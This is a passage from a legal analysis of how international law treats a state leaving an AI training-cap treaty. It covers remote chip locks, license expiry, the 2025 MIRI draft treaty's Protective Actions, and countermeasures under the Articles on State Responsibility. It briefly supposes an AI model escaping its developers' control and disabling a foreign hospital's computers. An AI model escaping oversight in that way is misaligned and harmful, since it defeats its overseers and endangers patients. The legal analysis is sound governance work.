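Disagreement about the risk does not remove the duty. The Commission's definition of risk includes a low probability of disastrous harm, which fits many experts' fears about AI fairly well. The Court agreed with an earlier opinion of the law of the sea tribunal that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". But the Commission wanted a state that demands an assessment to have more than a "vague and unsubstantiated apprehension". The other parties would need evidence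 about this training run, such as dangerous behavior in a smaller model that the withdrawing state had trained by the same methods.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, rely more heavily on precaution. They accept that scientists have not agreed on how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but argue that states must act anyway because the harm would be so great and irreversible. They treat the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law and combine it with the human right to life to derive a duty to regulate AI. The climate opinion supports a narrower role for precaution, as a guide to how much care a state must take. Even if Druzin and colleagues are right, a state could meet a duty to regulate without adopting the treaty's cap.

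### The rule grew up around physical harm

The most serious objection is that the Commission's prevention articles may not cover the kind of harm AI causes. They cover only activities that risk significant harm through their "physical consequences". The Commission chose this limit to keep the subject manageable, and excluded harm from monetary and socio-economic policies. It gave the example of stockpiling weapons, which does not in itself mean that someone will use them in a war, but does create a risk of disaster if they explode by accident.

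A lawyer for the leaving state could compare a powerful AI model to the stockpile, since other people's decision to misuse it is not a physical consequence of training it. The other parties would compare a model that escapes its developers' control to an accidental explosion. This comparison is imperfect because the danger of explosives comes from their physical properties, while a model acts through software. If an escaped model disabled a foreign hospital's computers and patients died, a tribunal could still find the physical link to the training too weak.

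The duty is easier to apply to pollution from the data centers themselves. *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers*, a preprint, applies it to emissions and water use, and estimates that the offshore facilities in its sample emit 21.4 million tons of carbon dioxide in their first year. The leaving state might have to answer for those emissions, but switching to cleaner electricity would resolve the complaint without reducing its AI training.

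The other parties' best reply is that the Commission's limit applies only to its own text, not to custom as a whole. The Corfu Channel case involved physical mines, but the Court stated the duty in terms of other states' rights. Governments have disagreed about how far that duty covers cyber operations. In the 2021 United Nations compilation on the subject, Japan and Estonia accepted a duty of due diligence over cyber operations from their territory. The United Kingdom said that state practice did not yet establish a specific customary rule of this kind.

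Legal writing on AI is similarly cautious. An analysis on Just Security concludes that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow companies to develop and deploy AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) on their territory. According to the analysis, this duty covers harm to foreign companies and individuals as well as to states. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) addresses who should pay after AI causes harm across borders, and draws on ideas such as pooled compensation from nuclear energy and vaccine schemes. Compensation funds might help victims, but they would not establish a breach that another government could act on before the harm occurs.

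### Variant 1 and the missing assessment

Suppose that in June, three months into the notice period in variant 1, another party writes to the leaving state, presents evidence that the planned training run could be dangerous, and asks for an assessment. The leaving state ignores the letter and starts training on March 2, the day after its exit.

The other party can point to a possible wrongful act that does not depend on the treaty. It would have to persuade a tribunal that the duty covers AI training and that the evidence called for an assessment, and it acts at its own risk if the tribunal disagrees. If it succeeds, it can demand the assessment, the relevant information and consultations, and perhaps a pause during the consultations. Once the leaving state has done all this, the breach is over, and the other party cannot rely on this duty to keep the chips locked just because the two governments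 still disagree.

A well-advised leaving state would not give the other parties even this ground for countermeasures. It could complete an assessment by August, send it to them on September 1, and give them the full six months to reply by the day its exit takes effect. If it also consulted them seriously and adopted reasonable safeguards, it could start the same training run on March 2 without any obvious breach of the duty to prevent harm.

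## The view that the treaty's own terms can permit the shutdown

A lawyer for the disabling state could argue that the shutdown is lawful without relying on countermeasures. The law of countermeasures excuses a state for breaking one of its own obligations. The disabling state needs no such excuse if locking the chips breaks no obligation, or if the leaving state agreed to it when it joined the treaty. It would then not matter that the leaving state in variant 1 committed no wrongful act.

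This argument is most useful to governments still drafting an AI treaty, because they can choose its terms. If the treaty has no terms on shutdowns, the argument depends on what general international law and other treaties allow.

### Exit releases both sides

States that accepted shared chip locks would almost certainly insist on a promise that nobody would use the locks against a party that obeyed the cap. But unless the treaty provides otherwise, Article 70 of the Vienna Convention releases both sides from their obligations when a state withdraws, so the leaving state loses that protection on the same day the cap stops binding it.

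The same applies to any duty to renew chip licenses. If each license lasts 30 days and the treaty obliges the key holder to renew it for parties, the key holder can stop renewing the withdrawing state's licenses after the exit. All 100,000 chips would stop working within 30 days without anyone sending them a command. The disabling state could call this retorsion, since it would only be withholding something it no longer owed.

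The International Court of Justice considered a similar argument about trade in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment. The United States had cut its imports of Nicaraguan sugar by 90 percent and then, in May 1985, imposed a full trade embargo. The Court did not regard these measures as unlawful intervention. It said that a state is "not bound to continue particular trade relations longer than it sees fit" unless a treaty or other specific obligation requires it to. But it held that the embargo violated a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce, which was still in force because the United States had only just given the required year's notice to end it.

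The judgment helps a key holder that stops renewing licenses, but Nicaragua lost future sales, while the leaving state would lose the use of equipment it already had. A tribunal could well see that as coercion, particularly if the key holder offered to resume renewals once the state returned to the cap. Sending the machines a direct command to stop is even harder to defend as retorsion, because it interferes with equipment on another state's territory.

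The disabling state would also have to check its other treaties, as the embargo shows. A trade agreement might guarantee continued technical support for the chips, or the parties might have set up the locks under a separate agreement that the exit does not end. Investment treaties are less likely to be an obstacle, because they usually protect foreign investors against the state where their property is located. A company with chips in the leaving state would probably have no claim under such a treaty against the disabling state.

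### Duties that survive the exit

Article 70 makes an exception for treaties that provide otherwise, so the parties can include a duty that still binds a state after it withdraws. A state that breaks that duty commits a wrongful act even though its withdrawal was lawful.

The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994, which protects foreign investment in energy, has a clause of this kind. It protects existing investments for 20 years after a state's withdrawal takes effect. Italy left on January 1, 2016, and four weeks later refused the British company Rockhopper permission to produce oil from a field off its Adriatic coast. In 2022 arbitrators held that the refusal was an unlawful expropriation and awarded the company about €190 million. An annulment committee set the award aside in 2025 because of a problem with one of the arbitrators, not because Italy had already left the treaty.

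A duty that survives withdrawal from an AI treaty could extend the cap for five years, keep inspectors in the data centers or require the departing state to give up its chips. The duty to give up chips fits a distinction in the International Law Commission's general commentary, reprinted in the United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012). A state may have to restore an earlier situation after finishing a lawful activity, and the wrongful act is then its failure to do so. Likewise, a state could lawfully leave an AI treaty but commit a wrongful act by keeping its chips afterwards.

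Surviving duties can also protect the leaving state. A government that thought it might someday leave could ask that the promise not to use the locks also survive withdrawal. Another party that locked the departed state's chips after the exit would then break the treaty, and would again need a wrongful act by that state to justify the shutdown.

### Clauses that permit the shutdown directly

The parties could instead agree that any of them may lock the chips of a state that leaves. When a state breaks a duty that survives withdrawal, the others can respond with countermeasures, but they must meet the usual conditions, such as warning and proportionality. A direct permission lets them act without a breach, and the treaty sets most of the limits.

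Consent is one legal basis for such a clause. Under Article 20 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state's valid consent to a particular act makes that act lawful toward it, as long as the act stays within the limits of the consent. A state can consent in advance, but according to the Commission's commentary it must do so freely and clearly, and other states may not presume that it would have agreed if asked. If a state allows foreign troops on its territory for a fixed period, its consent does not cover a longer stay. Similarly, a state that accepts chip locks "to verify compliance with this treaty" has probably not agreed to a shutdown after it has left. A state that disables the chips would normally have to prove the consent it relied on.

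The leaving state might also try to withdraw its consent. In the late 1990s the Democratic Republic of the Congo let Ugandan troops operate against rebels in its eastern provinces, and later told them to leave. The International Court of Justice held in 2005 that Congo could withdraw its consent without any particular formality. The disabling state's best reply is that a state cannot cancel a treaty commitment just by changing its mind, as it can an informal invitation. That reply requires a commitment that outlasts the exit, so the clause should state that the permission continues after withdrawal and for how long.

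The second basis is Article 55, under which special rules agreed between states displace the general rules on responsibility. The parties could use it to loosen or tighten the conditions on countermeasures. Members of the World Trade Organization have tightened them by agreeing to obtain authorization from its dispute settlement body before they retaliate against a member that ignores a ruling.

An AI treaty that says nothing about shutdowns would leave the customary law on countermeasures in place. In Archer Daniels Midland, the arbitrators applied customary law because they found that the investment chapter of the North American Free Trade Agreement neither provided for countermeasures nor prohibited them. The International Law Commission likewise wrote that a special rule displaces a general one only if the two are actually inconsistent or the parties discernibly meant to exclude the general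 rule. A treaty that only mentions chip locks in a technical annex would probably not meet either condition.

### The 2025 draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty with both kinds of clause. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that believes superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at every mental task) is likely to cause human extinction. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations.

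Article XV of the draft is a supreme interests clause that requires 12 months' notice. During that time, a departing party must help the others ensure that it cannot build dangerous AI after it leaves. This includes moving all its larger chip clusters out of the country to a place the treaty's Executive Council approves, or making them permanently inoperable. The threshold is low, the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The drafters acknowledge that these requirements go beyond any they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses.

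Article XII directly permits a party to take "Protective Actions" against a state if there is credible evidence that the state is developing superintelligence or is about to. The actions must be necessary and proportionate to stop it, and except in emergencies the party must first try milder steps such as sanctions. The permitted actions include cyber operations to sabotage AI development, seizure of chips and military strikes. Under the last paragraph of Article XV, a state that has withdrawn "remains subject to Protective Actions" if credible evidence indicates that it is working toward superintelligence.

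Remotely locking a data center's chips fits this list fairly well, but the draft does not require the parties to install locks. Scher and colleagues mention them only in their notes, as an option for governments that want to make withdrawal harder. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters, or all new chips could require continuing approval from several parties. Governments that adopted only the draft's main text would be allowed to disable chips but would have no ready means of doing so remotely.

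Article XII would also change who bears the risk of a mistake. Under the general law, the state taking countermeasures bears it. The draft requires only credible evidence, so a state that acted on credible intelligence that later proved wrong might owe nothing.

The Executive Council would review each Protective Action, but this may be a weak check. According to MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, the council would at first consist of the United States and China and decide by unanimous consensus. Either country could then presumably block a finding against itself. Only parties may raise a concern under the draft's dispute procedure, so a former party could not start it.

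### Doubts about the wording

Article XII of the draft covers activities aimed at superintelligence "in violation of" the draft's other articles, which a state that has withdrawn can no longer violate. The article was not written mainly with former parties in mind. The last paragraph of Article XV omits the words "in violation of", so it gives the disabling state a better argument.

That paragraph still requires evidence that the former party is working toward superintelligence. A withdrawing state that trains a large model for drug research could deny that it is. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, addresses this in its definitions, under which unauthorized AI development above the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

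The assumption is easy to apply but very broad. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the cap. A former party that trained a similar model would count as seeking superintelligence, even though DeepSeek-R1 was not superintelligent. If the parties had clearly agreed to this assumption, a tribunal should probably apply it. Otherwise, a tribunal would be more likely to ask what the leaving state was trying to build.

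Governments have disputed vague treaty permissions before. Under the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee for Cyprus, Britain, Greece and Turkey each reserved "the right to take action" to restore the constitutional order the treaty protected. Turkey relied on this clause when it invaded the island in July 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek military government. Lawyers still disagree about whether "action" included military force.

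The leaving state would probably argue that a tribunal should read any limit on its sovereignty narrowly. In a 2009 case about navigation on the San Juan River, the International Court of Justice accepted only part of this reasoning, saying that a court should not presume limits on a state's sovereignty over its territory but need not start from a restrictive reading of a treaty that creates them. A tribunal should therefore give the ordinary meaning to a clause that names remote chip locks and specifies when parties may use them. A general reference to "appropriate measures" is much less likely to justify disabling 100,000 chips.

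The companion version states that its drafters are "not well-versed in international law" and expect experts to revise the text. Governments negotiating a real treaty would have to decide some points that the draft leaves open. For example, Article XII commits "Parties" not to treat Protective Actions as provocative or answer them with reprisals. A state that has withdrawn could argue that this commitment binds only Parties, so it never gave up its right to retaliate after leaving.

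### How nuclear suppliers handle withdrawal

Nuclear supply agreements are the closest existing model for a duty to give up chips. Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act requires most American agreements with states that lack nuclear weapons to give the United States "the right to require the return" of nuclear materials and equipment it has supplied, and of material such as plutonium that the other state has produced with them. The right arises if that state detonates a nuclear device or "terminates or abrogates an agreement providing for IAEA safeguards" (inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency).

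The wording may leave a small gap, because a state that left the Non-Proliferation Treaty could argue that its inspection agreement had lapsed automatically and that the state had not terminated it. This argument is rather weak, since the state's own decision would have ended the inspections, but better drafting could remove it. In Resolution 1887, the UN Security Council encouraged suppliers to require a right of return that also covers withdrawal from the inspection agreement and violations of it.

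The 2008 nuclear agreement between the United States and India is more detailed. Once cooperation has ended, each party may require the return of what it supplied, but it must give notice on or before the date the agreement terminates. It must consult the other party before using this right, and both parties recognize in the text that using it would have "profound implications for their relations". It must also pay fair market value for what it takes back. Inspections continue for as long as the supplied items remain in the country, even if the agreement ends.

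These clauses support surviving duties much better than they support direct permissions. They give the supplier a right to demand its goods back, but no right to enter the recipient country and disable a reactor. If the recipient refused to return the goods, it would commit a wrongful act, and the supplier would have to consider countermeasures. The clauses are also narrower than Article XV of the 2025 draft, which covers every large chip cluster in the departing state, including chips that state designed and made itself.

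A state that supplies AI chips could copy the nuclear model without waiting for a global treaty. It could sell chips to another state on condition that the buyer return them, or let the supplier lock them, if the buyer left an AI treaty. The condition would bind the buyer under the supply agreement, so it would still apply after the buyer left the AI treaty.

### A former party as a third state

A state that has left an AI treaty might object that the treaty can no longer impose anything on it. It could invoke the consent rule for third states in Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, because the Convention defines a third state as one that is not a party. Under Article 35, a third state takes on an obligation only if the parties intend this and it expressly accepts the obligation in writing. The 2025 draft makes the objection easier to make because it expressly describes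 a state that has withdrawn as a non-party.

If the objection were right, no treaty duty could bind a state after it withdrew, yet Article 70 clearly allows treaties to regulate what happens after an exit. A former party also differs from an outsider because it agreed to the terms when it joined. If a tribunal did insist on applying Article 35, the other parties could argue that the state accepted the clause in writing when it ratified the treaty. This reply seems to defeat the objection, provided the treaty's text is clear that the clause continues to apply after withdrawal.

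The treaty's permission has no legal effect against states that never joined. Article XII of the draft covers them too, but they never agreed to it, so a party that locked their chips would be relying on an agreement between other governments.

Scher and colleagues cite the UN Security Council's sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test as precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty. But the Council's power comes from the UN Charter, which bound North Korea as a UN member whether or not it still belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The parties to an AI treaty would have no comparable authority over outsiders.

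A state can also consent only for itself. If another country's government was renting some of the locked chips, the leaving state's consent would not excuse a breach of any obligation the disabling state owed to that government.

### Clauses that go too far

No treaty can make every kind of shutdown lawful. The Commission wrote that states cannot authorize acts that violate peremptory norms, even between themselves, and it gave the ban on aggression as one example of such a norm. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's duties under the Charter also prevail over its duties under other treaties.

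Article XII is vulnerable on this point because it permits military strikes as well as cyber operations. It refers to the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that the threat may require action in advance. But Article 51 applies if an armed attack occurs, and training an AI model is not normally an armed attack. The drafters cite as precedents the Stuxnet code that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These show that states use such methods, but they are poor evidence that the methods are lawful. According to MIRI's summary, the agreement "acknowledges" a right to conduct such operations, but acknowledging the right would add nothing if it did not already exist.

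A leaving state could argue that the military clause, Article XII, made the whole agreement void, including the cap. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicted with a peremptory norm when the parties concluded it, and Article 44 does not allow them to remove the offending clause and keep the rest. A tribunal would probably try to avoid this result by reading Article XII to permit only force that the Charter already allows. Even so, the drafters would be taking a considerable risk for little legal benefit.

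The treaty's shutdown clause could reduce the risk by separating chip locks from military action. A lock that stops a chip without damaging it is unlikely to count as a use of force, so states can more safely agree to it in advance. The clause could also exclude chips that run hospitals and other essential services, since shutting them down might endanger lives.

### Whether states would sign

A duty to surrender chips makes leaving very expensive. At the draft's 2025 price, 100,000 chips would cost roughly $3.1 billion, excluding buildings and power supply. The American agreement with India requires payment for returned items, but Article XV of the draft does not. A government might reasonably conclude that it would have a formal right to leave but could not use it in practice.

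Scher and colleagues accept that their draft makes withdrawal difficult. They want to prevent one state's exit from starting a race in which others leave too, and the draft would bind rivals in the same way. This could be a reason to join for a government that mainly fears being overtaken. But after surrendering its chips, a country that makes its own could rebuild more easily than one that imports them, so the clause would burden importers more.

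MIRI acknowledges the common objection that governments lack the political will for such an agreement, and expects the United States and China to start with much smaller commitments. Early agreements are therefore likely to have weaker exit terms than the draft, and perhaps none that cover chips. Governments could offer a compromise, such as payment for surrendered chips or a lock that expires after two years. Either would make the clause easier to accept while still slowing a state that wanted to withdraw and immediately start a large training run.

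### Variant 4 and the duty to surrender chips

Suppose the leaving state in variant 4 gives notice on March 1. Its refusal to surrender its chips is a wrongful act only if the treaty still required the surrender at the time, which depends on how the parties worded the exit clause.

| What the exit clause provides | Position on the following March 1 | What the other parties can do |
|---|---|---|
| The exit takes effect only after surrender | The state is still a party, and the cap still binds it | Demand that it surrender the chips and stay under the cap for as long as it remains a party |
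| The state must surrender its chips during the notice period | The state has left after breaking a duty | Demand reparation, though a claim to the chips themselves is open to dispute |
| The duty to surrender continues until the state performs it | The state has left but still owes its chips | Demand the chips |
| The others may lock any chips that the state has not surrendered | The state has left, having agreed to the locks in advance | Lock the chips without relying on a breach |

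If surrender is a condition of leaving, a state that refuses it remains bound by the treaty. This benefits the other parties most, but they also remain bound, including by any promise not to use the locks. The disabling state must therefore justify the shutdown as a countermeasure against the refusal.

The 2025 draft is closest to the second row. It requires the departing state to surrender or disable its chips "during this 12-month period", but doesn't make this a condition of leaving. The departing state could argue that it had until the last day to comply, and that the duty expired with the treaty. The other parties would reply that it broke its duty to cooperate as soon as it refused, and that nobody can move 100,000 chips out of a country on the last day.

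The other parties would then have trouble claiming the chips as reparation, because restitution restores the situation before the breach, when the leaving state still had its chips. They want the state to perform its duty, which they can normally demand only while the duty lasts. They could compare the chips to an unpaid debt that fell due before the exit, and point out that the duty was meant to keep the state from building dangerous AI "after withdrawal". These are reasonable arguments, but a tribunal might still decide that the duty ended with the notice period.

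The disabling state could also rely on the draft's direct permission. In variant 4, however, the leaving state has not trained above the cap, and its refusal to give up valuable hardware is weak evidence that it is working toward superintelligence. The drafters could avoid this problem by adding that the duty to surrender hardware continues after withdrawal until the state has performed it.

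## Which states may respond, and what they must do first

A state that trains secretly during its notice period, or leaves without giving notice, probably commits a wrongful act. The Articles on State Responsibility let injured states respond with countermeasures, which might include locking that state's chips, but leave open whether other states may do so. Before taking countermeasures, a state must demand that the violator meet its obligations, and in some cases it must suspend them once the dispute is before a tribunal. The suspension rule has an odd result if the violator has already left the treaty, because filing a case could force the state that locked the chips to unlock them.

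### Injured states and other interested states

When one party breaks a treaty between two states, the other is injured. Injury is harder to establish under an AI treaty with a dozen parties, because each party owes compliance with the cap to the whole group. Under Article 42, a breach of such an obligation injures another party only if it specially affects that party or radically changes the position of all the others.

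A state is specially affected by a breach if it suffers more than the other states to which the duty is owed. In the International Law Commission's example, a state that pollutes the high seas breaches a duty it owes to many states, but those whose beaches or fisheries the pollution reaches are specially affected. If someone used the model from the secret run in variant 2 to attack a country's hospitals, that country would be specially affected. A rival that had only lost part of its lead would have a weaker claim, since several other parties could make the same one.

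Under Article 48, a state that is not injured may still invoke responsibility if the duty protects a collective interest of a group to which it belongs, or if the duty is owed to the international community as a whole. It can demand that the responsible state stop, promise not to repeat the breach and make reparation to those it harmed. But Article 49 mentions only injured states when it permits countermeasures, so a party that relies on Article 48 can protest, and perhaps sue, but it is unclear whether it may lock any chips.

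### Disarmament treaties and AI caps

The other test in Article 42 is more promising for the parties to an AI treaty. The United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) require the breach to change the other states' position "with respect to the further performance of the obligation". The Commission took this idea from the Vienna Convention and gave disarmament treaties as an example. Each party gives up a weapon because the others do, so one party's secret arsenal removes the reason for everyone else's restraint. The Commission concluded that every other party may then react individually, even without measurable damage.

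A cap on AI training works much the same way. Scher and colleagues argue that if only cautious states stop, the others will continue toward superintelligence, and that every party will want assurance that nobody is running a secret project. A government that discovered a hidden training run on 20,000 chips would have to reconsider its own compliance immediately.

The leaving state could reply that this describes only countries able to train large models. A party with no large data center gives up nothing by obeying the cap, so another state's breach does not change its position, and Article 42 requires the breach to change the position of all the other parties. This reading of Article 42 seems too strict. The Commission also gave treaties creating nuclear-weapon-free zones as an example, though few members of such zones could build a bomb.

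A better objection is that the parties may have adopted the cap because any huge training run might cause a catastrophe. Each would then have a reason to obey it whatever the others do, since a second dangerous run would only add to the risk. The treaty would resemble a human rights treaty, under which one government's use of torture gives the others no reason to start torturing. Breaches of such treaties normally fall under Article 48. An AI treaty would probably serve both purposes, and a tribunal might look at the negotiating record to see whether governments had accepted the cap only because their rivals did.

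The size of the breach also matters, because the Commission wanted this category of injured states to remain narrow. A company that exceeded the cap by 2 percent through a miscalculation would hardly change every party's position. The secret run in variant 2 is far more serious. If the cap were 10^24 operations, as in the 2025 draft, and each chip performed 4 × 10^14 operations per second, 20,000 chips would reach the cap in about a day and a half. Over the full 60 days, they would perform about 40 times as many operations as the cap allows.

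A tribunal would therefore probably treat a deliberate run of this size as injuring every party. The drafters could remove most of the doubt by stating in the treaty that such a run does so. A state that joined the treaty in December, after the secret run, would not be injured, because nobody owed it compliance with the cap in June and July.

### Countermeasures by states that are not injured

The International Court of Justice has considered countermeasures by outside states once, in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment. The United States had acted against Nicaragua partly on the ground that Nicaragua was supporting armed groups in neighboring countries. The Court held that Nicaragua's alleged acts could justify proportionate countermeasures only by the neighbors that were their victims, not by an outside state such as the United States.

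Many lawyers read this as a general prohibition. In *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, a Chatham House paper, Dias (2024) suggests that the Court may have meant only that the United States had not met the conditions in that case.

In 2000 the Commission's special rapporteur, James Crawford, proposed an express right for non-injured states to take countermeasures against breaches of collective obligations. Many governments objected. Britain called such measures "potentially highly destabilizing of treaty relations", and others feared they would undermine the Security Council. The Commission dropped the proposal and adopted Article 54, which preserves the right to take "lawful measures" but leaves open whether countermeasures are among them.

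The Commission's commentary in *Countermeasures* describes a handful of earlier examples. In 1998 European governments banned Yugoslav flights over the crisis in Kosovo. Britain's aviation agreement with Yugoslavia required a year's notice, which Britain was at first prepared to give. It then stopped the flights at once, saying that President Milosevic had forfeited the right to insist on "the 12 months notice". Yugoslavia protested that this was unlawful. The Commission considered the practice as a whole "limited and rather embryonic".

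State practice has grown considerably since 2001, and includes measures against Myanmar, Libya, Syria and Belarus. The largest example is the response to Russia's occupation of Crimea in 2014 and its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Members of the European Union and the G7, and many other states, froze Russian assets, restricted trade and banned Russian aircraft. An Italian court said in 2022 that the EU's measures were legally "real countermeasures". In January 2023 the EU's Council added a passage to its sanctions decision that linked the measures to Russia's violation of the ban on the use of force.

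In November 2023 the United States suspended its obligations under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. It said in its notice that "lawful countermeasures" and other steps had failed to bring Russia back into compliance, but it based the suspension itself on a fundamental change of circumstances. As a party to the treaty, it could also have claimed to be an injured state, so the episode is weak evidence of what states that are not injured may do.

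It is hard to tell how many of these measures were countermeasures. Jackson and Paddeu (2024), in *Countermeasures of Others*, point out that many sanctions are probably consistent with international law, so states that impose them together are not necessarily taking countermeasures together. Dias adds that in most of the examples, the governments did not seem to think they were using such a right. She concluded in 2024 that the evidence for the right was still insufficient, though support was growing.

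### What governments have said

Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, raised the question for cyber operations in May 2019, when she said that states without a direct injury may use countermeasures to support a victim. Schmitt and Watts (2021), in *Collective Cyber Countermeasures*, thought the statement deserved to be taken seriously and at face value. France rejected the idea within months. National positions in CCDCOE's *Countermeasures*, together with Switzerland's later statement to the UN, show how far governments still differ:

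| State | Year | May a state that is not injured take countermeasures? |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2019 | Yes, to support the victim of an unlawful cyber operation |
| France | 2019 | No |
| New Zealand | 2020 | Perhaps, in limited circumstances and at the victim's request |
| Canada | 2022 | Not yet, because there is too little state practice |
| Poland | 2022 | Yes, particularly against breaches of peremptory norms |
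| Ireland | 2023 | Yes, in limited circumstances, particularly against breaches of peremptory norms |
| Costa Rica | 2023 | Yes, for duties owed to all states or at the injured state's request |
| Denmark | 2023 | Unsettled, but perhaps for duties owed to all states |
| Austria | 2024 | Yes, for duties owed to all states |
| Switzerland | 2025 | Yes, at least for duties owed to all states |

Delerue (2025), in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, counts only six states that unequivocally support some form of countermeasure by a state that is not injured: Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, Estonia, Ireland and Poland. Russia, China, Iran and Brazil have objected to the idea more generally. Strasberg and Gherezghiher (2025), who favor collective countermeasures, also acknowledge that there is no international consensus.

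Many governments have not taken a position. ComplexDiscovery reported that by early 2026, 17 of NATO's 32 members had published their own views on international law in cyberspace. Another ten relied solely on a common EU declaration from November 2024, and five had published nothing.

Even the statements that support countermeasures by uninjured states would rarely cover an AI treaty. Austria's examples are aggression and genocide, which breach duties owed to every state. If a dozen governments agreed to a training cap, they would owe compliance only to each other. Costa Rica's position is broader because it would let any state act if an injured state asked.

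This could matter if a state outside the treaty controls the locks. For example, the government of a country where a company designs AI chips might hold the signing key. Dias concludes that a state with no legal interest in the breach may not take countermeasures for the victim, though it may assist the victim's own countermeasures if the assistance breaks no other rule. On this view, the outside state could probably explain to an injured party how the lock works, but it would need its own justification to send the stop command itself. It could still stop renewing licenses it had no duty to renew, since that would be retorsion.

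The same problem could arise among the parties if a lock needs two key holders to act together. Each would be responsible for its own part in the shutdown. If every party is injured, both key holders may take part, but if only one of them is injured, the other's cooperation could be unlawful.

### The demand and the notice

Before an injured state takes countermeasures, Article 52 requires it to call on the responsible state to stop any continuing breach and make reparation. This demand can alert a state that does not know it is in breach, for instance because one of its companies hid a training run from the government. The International Court treated a prior demand as a condition of lawful countermeasures in the Danube case, and Dias regards the requirement as customary law. The demand needs no special form, so a diplomatic note is enough, and perhaps a public condemnation that covers the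 breach.

The demand's content matters more than its form, because the demand must concern something the other state still owes. After the exit in variant 2, demanding only a return to the cap would probably not satisfy Article 52.

The injured state must also announce its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate, which it may do in the same message as the demand. The United States, Britain, Germany and Japan have disputed that customary law strictly requires this second step. An injured state can generally take countermeasures while negotiations continue.

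Article 52 sets no timetable, but a treaty can. Under Article XI of the 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, a party that receives a concern about its compliance must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within 5 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows 10 days to answer a similar request. The draft's deadlines are short for diplomacy, but they still leave time to far exceed its cap on computation. At the same assumed speed per chip, 100,000 chips would perform about five times the cap in 36 hours and 17 times in 5 days.

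Raising a concern under the draft is also not quite the same as making a demand, since a party might ask only for an explanation. A careful government would ask in one letter for both an explanation and an end to the breach. After a state withdraws, the draft's procedure for raising concerns is no longer available, so the remaining parties would have to rely on Article 52.

### Urgent countermeasures

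Under Article 52(2), an injured state may skip the notice and the offer to negotiate if it urgently needs to act to preserve its rights, including its right to take countermeasures. The Commission was thinking of a state that moves its money out of foreign banks as soon as it learns that another government plans to freeze it. Under the text, the injured state must still make the demand, although in an urgent case it might act immediately afterwards.

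Locking chips resembles freezing a bank account because a warning gives the target time to evade it. The leaving state could remove the locks or disconnect the data centers. That danger depends on how the locks are designed. If each chip stops working unless it receives a new license every 30 days, and nobody can bypass the lock, the disabling state loses nothing by giving a week's notice. But if the lock depends on a command that the leaving state can block by cutting a cable, even an hour's notice may give it enough time to do so.

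The case for urgent action also depends on the kind of breach. In variant 3 the leaving state is still training unlawfully, so every day of delay makes the injury worse. In variant 2 the unlawful run has ended, and the other parties want the leaving state to delete the model. Its engineers could copy the model to other storage within hours, but they don't need AI chips to do that, so an urgent lock on the chips would do little to protect the claim to deletion.

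Several governments reject an absolute duty of prior notice for cyber countermeasures. Their reasons, collected in CCDCOE's *Countermeasures*, apply unevenly to chip locks:

- Britain said in 2018 that a state answering a covert cyber intrusion should not have to expose highly sensitive capabilities.
- Israel argued in 2020 that cyber events can move extremely fast and that the other side may thwart an operation it expects. It considered notice more practical in fields such as international trade.
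- Norway would allow a state to omit notice if it might reveal sensitive methods or prevent the countermeasure from having the necessary effect.
- The Netherlands would dispense with notice when a state must act immediately to enforce its rights and prevent further damage.

The British argument is weak for a lock that the leaving state accepted by treaty, because the lock's existence is not secret. Israel's point about thwarting an operation is more relevant, at least for locks that engineers can defeat. The Czech Republic accepts a narrower exception, which waives notice in urgent cases but still requires the injured state to demand compliance. Dias found that at least five states, including Britain and the United States, would sometimes waive the demand too, but Dias did not think this had changed the law.

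### Filing a case could unlock the chips

Under Article 52(3), a state must suspend its countermeasures without undue delay once the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is pending before a court or tribunal that can make binding decisions. The Commission reasoned that the injured state can then ask the tribunal for provisional orders, which serve much the same purpose as countermeasures.

A former party may meet the first condition before another party locks its chips. In variant 2, the secret run ended on July 30, and the cap stopped binding the leaving state the following March 1. If another party locks the chips in April, the leaving state needs only to bring the dispute before a competent tribunal. The other party would then have to unlock the chips, even though the leaving state had not deleted the model or paid anything.

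The answer is less clear in the other variants:

| Situation | Has the wrongful act ceased? | Effect of bringing a case |
|---|---|---|
| Variant 2, after the exit | Yes, when the secret run ended | The disabling state must unlock the chips |
| Variant 3, within the missing 12 months | Probably not, if only the lock stopped the training | The chips can stay locked |
| Variant 3, after those 12 months | Yes, if the exit was merely delayed | The disabling state must unlock the chips |
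| Variant 4, if the duty to surrender chips continues | No, while the state refuses to surrender them | The chips can stay locked |

In the second row, the leaving state could argue that its wrongful act ended when its chips stopped working. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body considered a related argument in 2008, in a dispute over European restrictions on hormone-treated beef. The European Communities claimed to have corrected the restrictions and wanted the United States and Canada to suspend their retaliation while the dispute was pending. The Appellate Body did not accept that Article 52 supported this. It read the Articles as allowing countermeasures to continue until the responsible state ends its wrongful act "by fully complying with its obligations". A state that stopped training only because its chips are locked has not complied in that sense.

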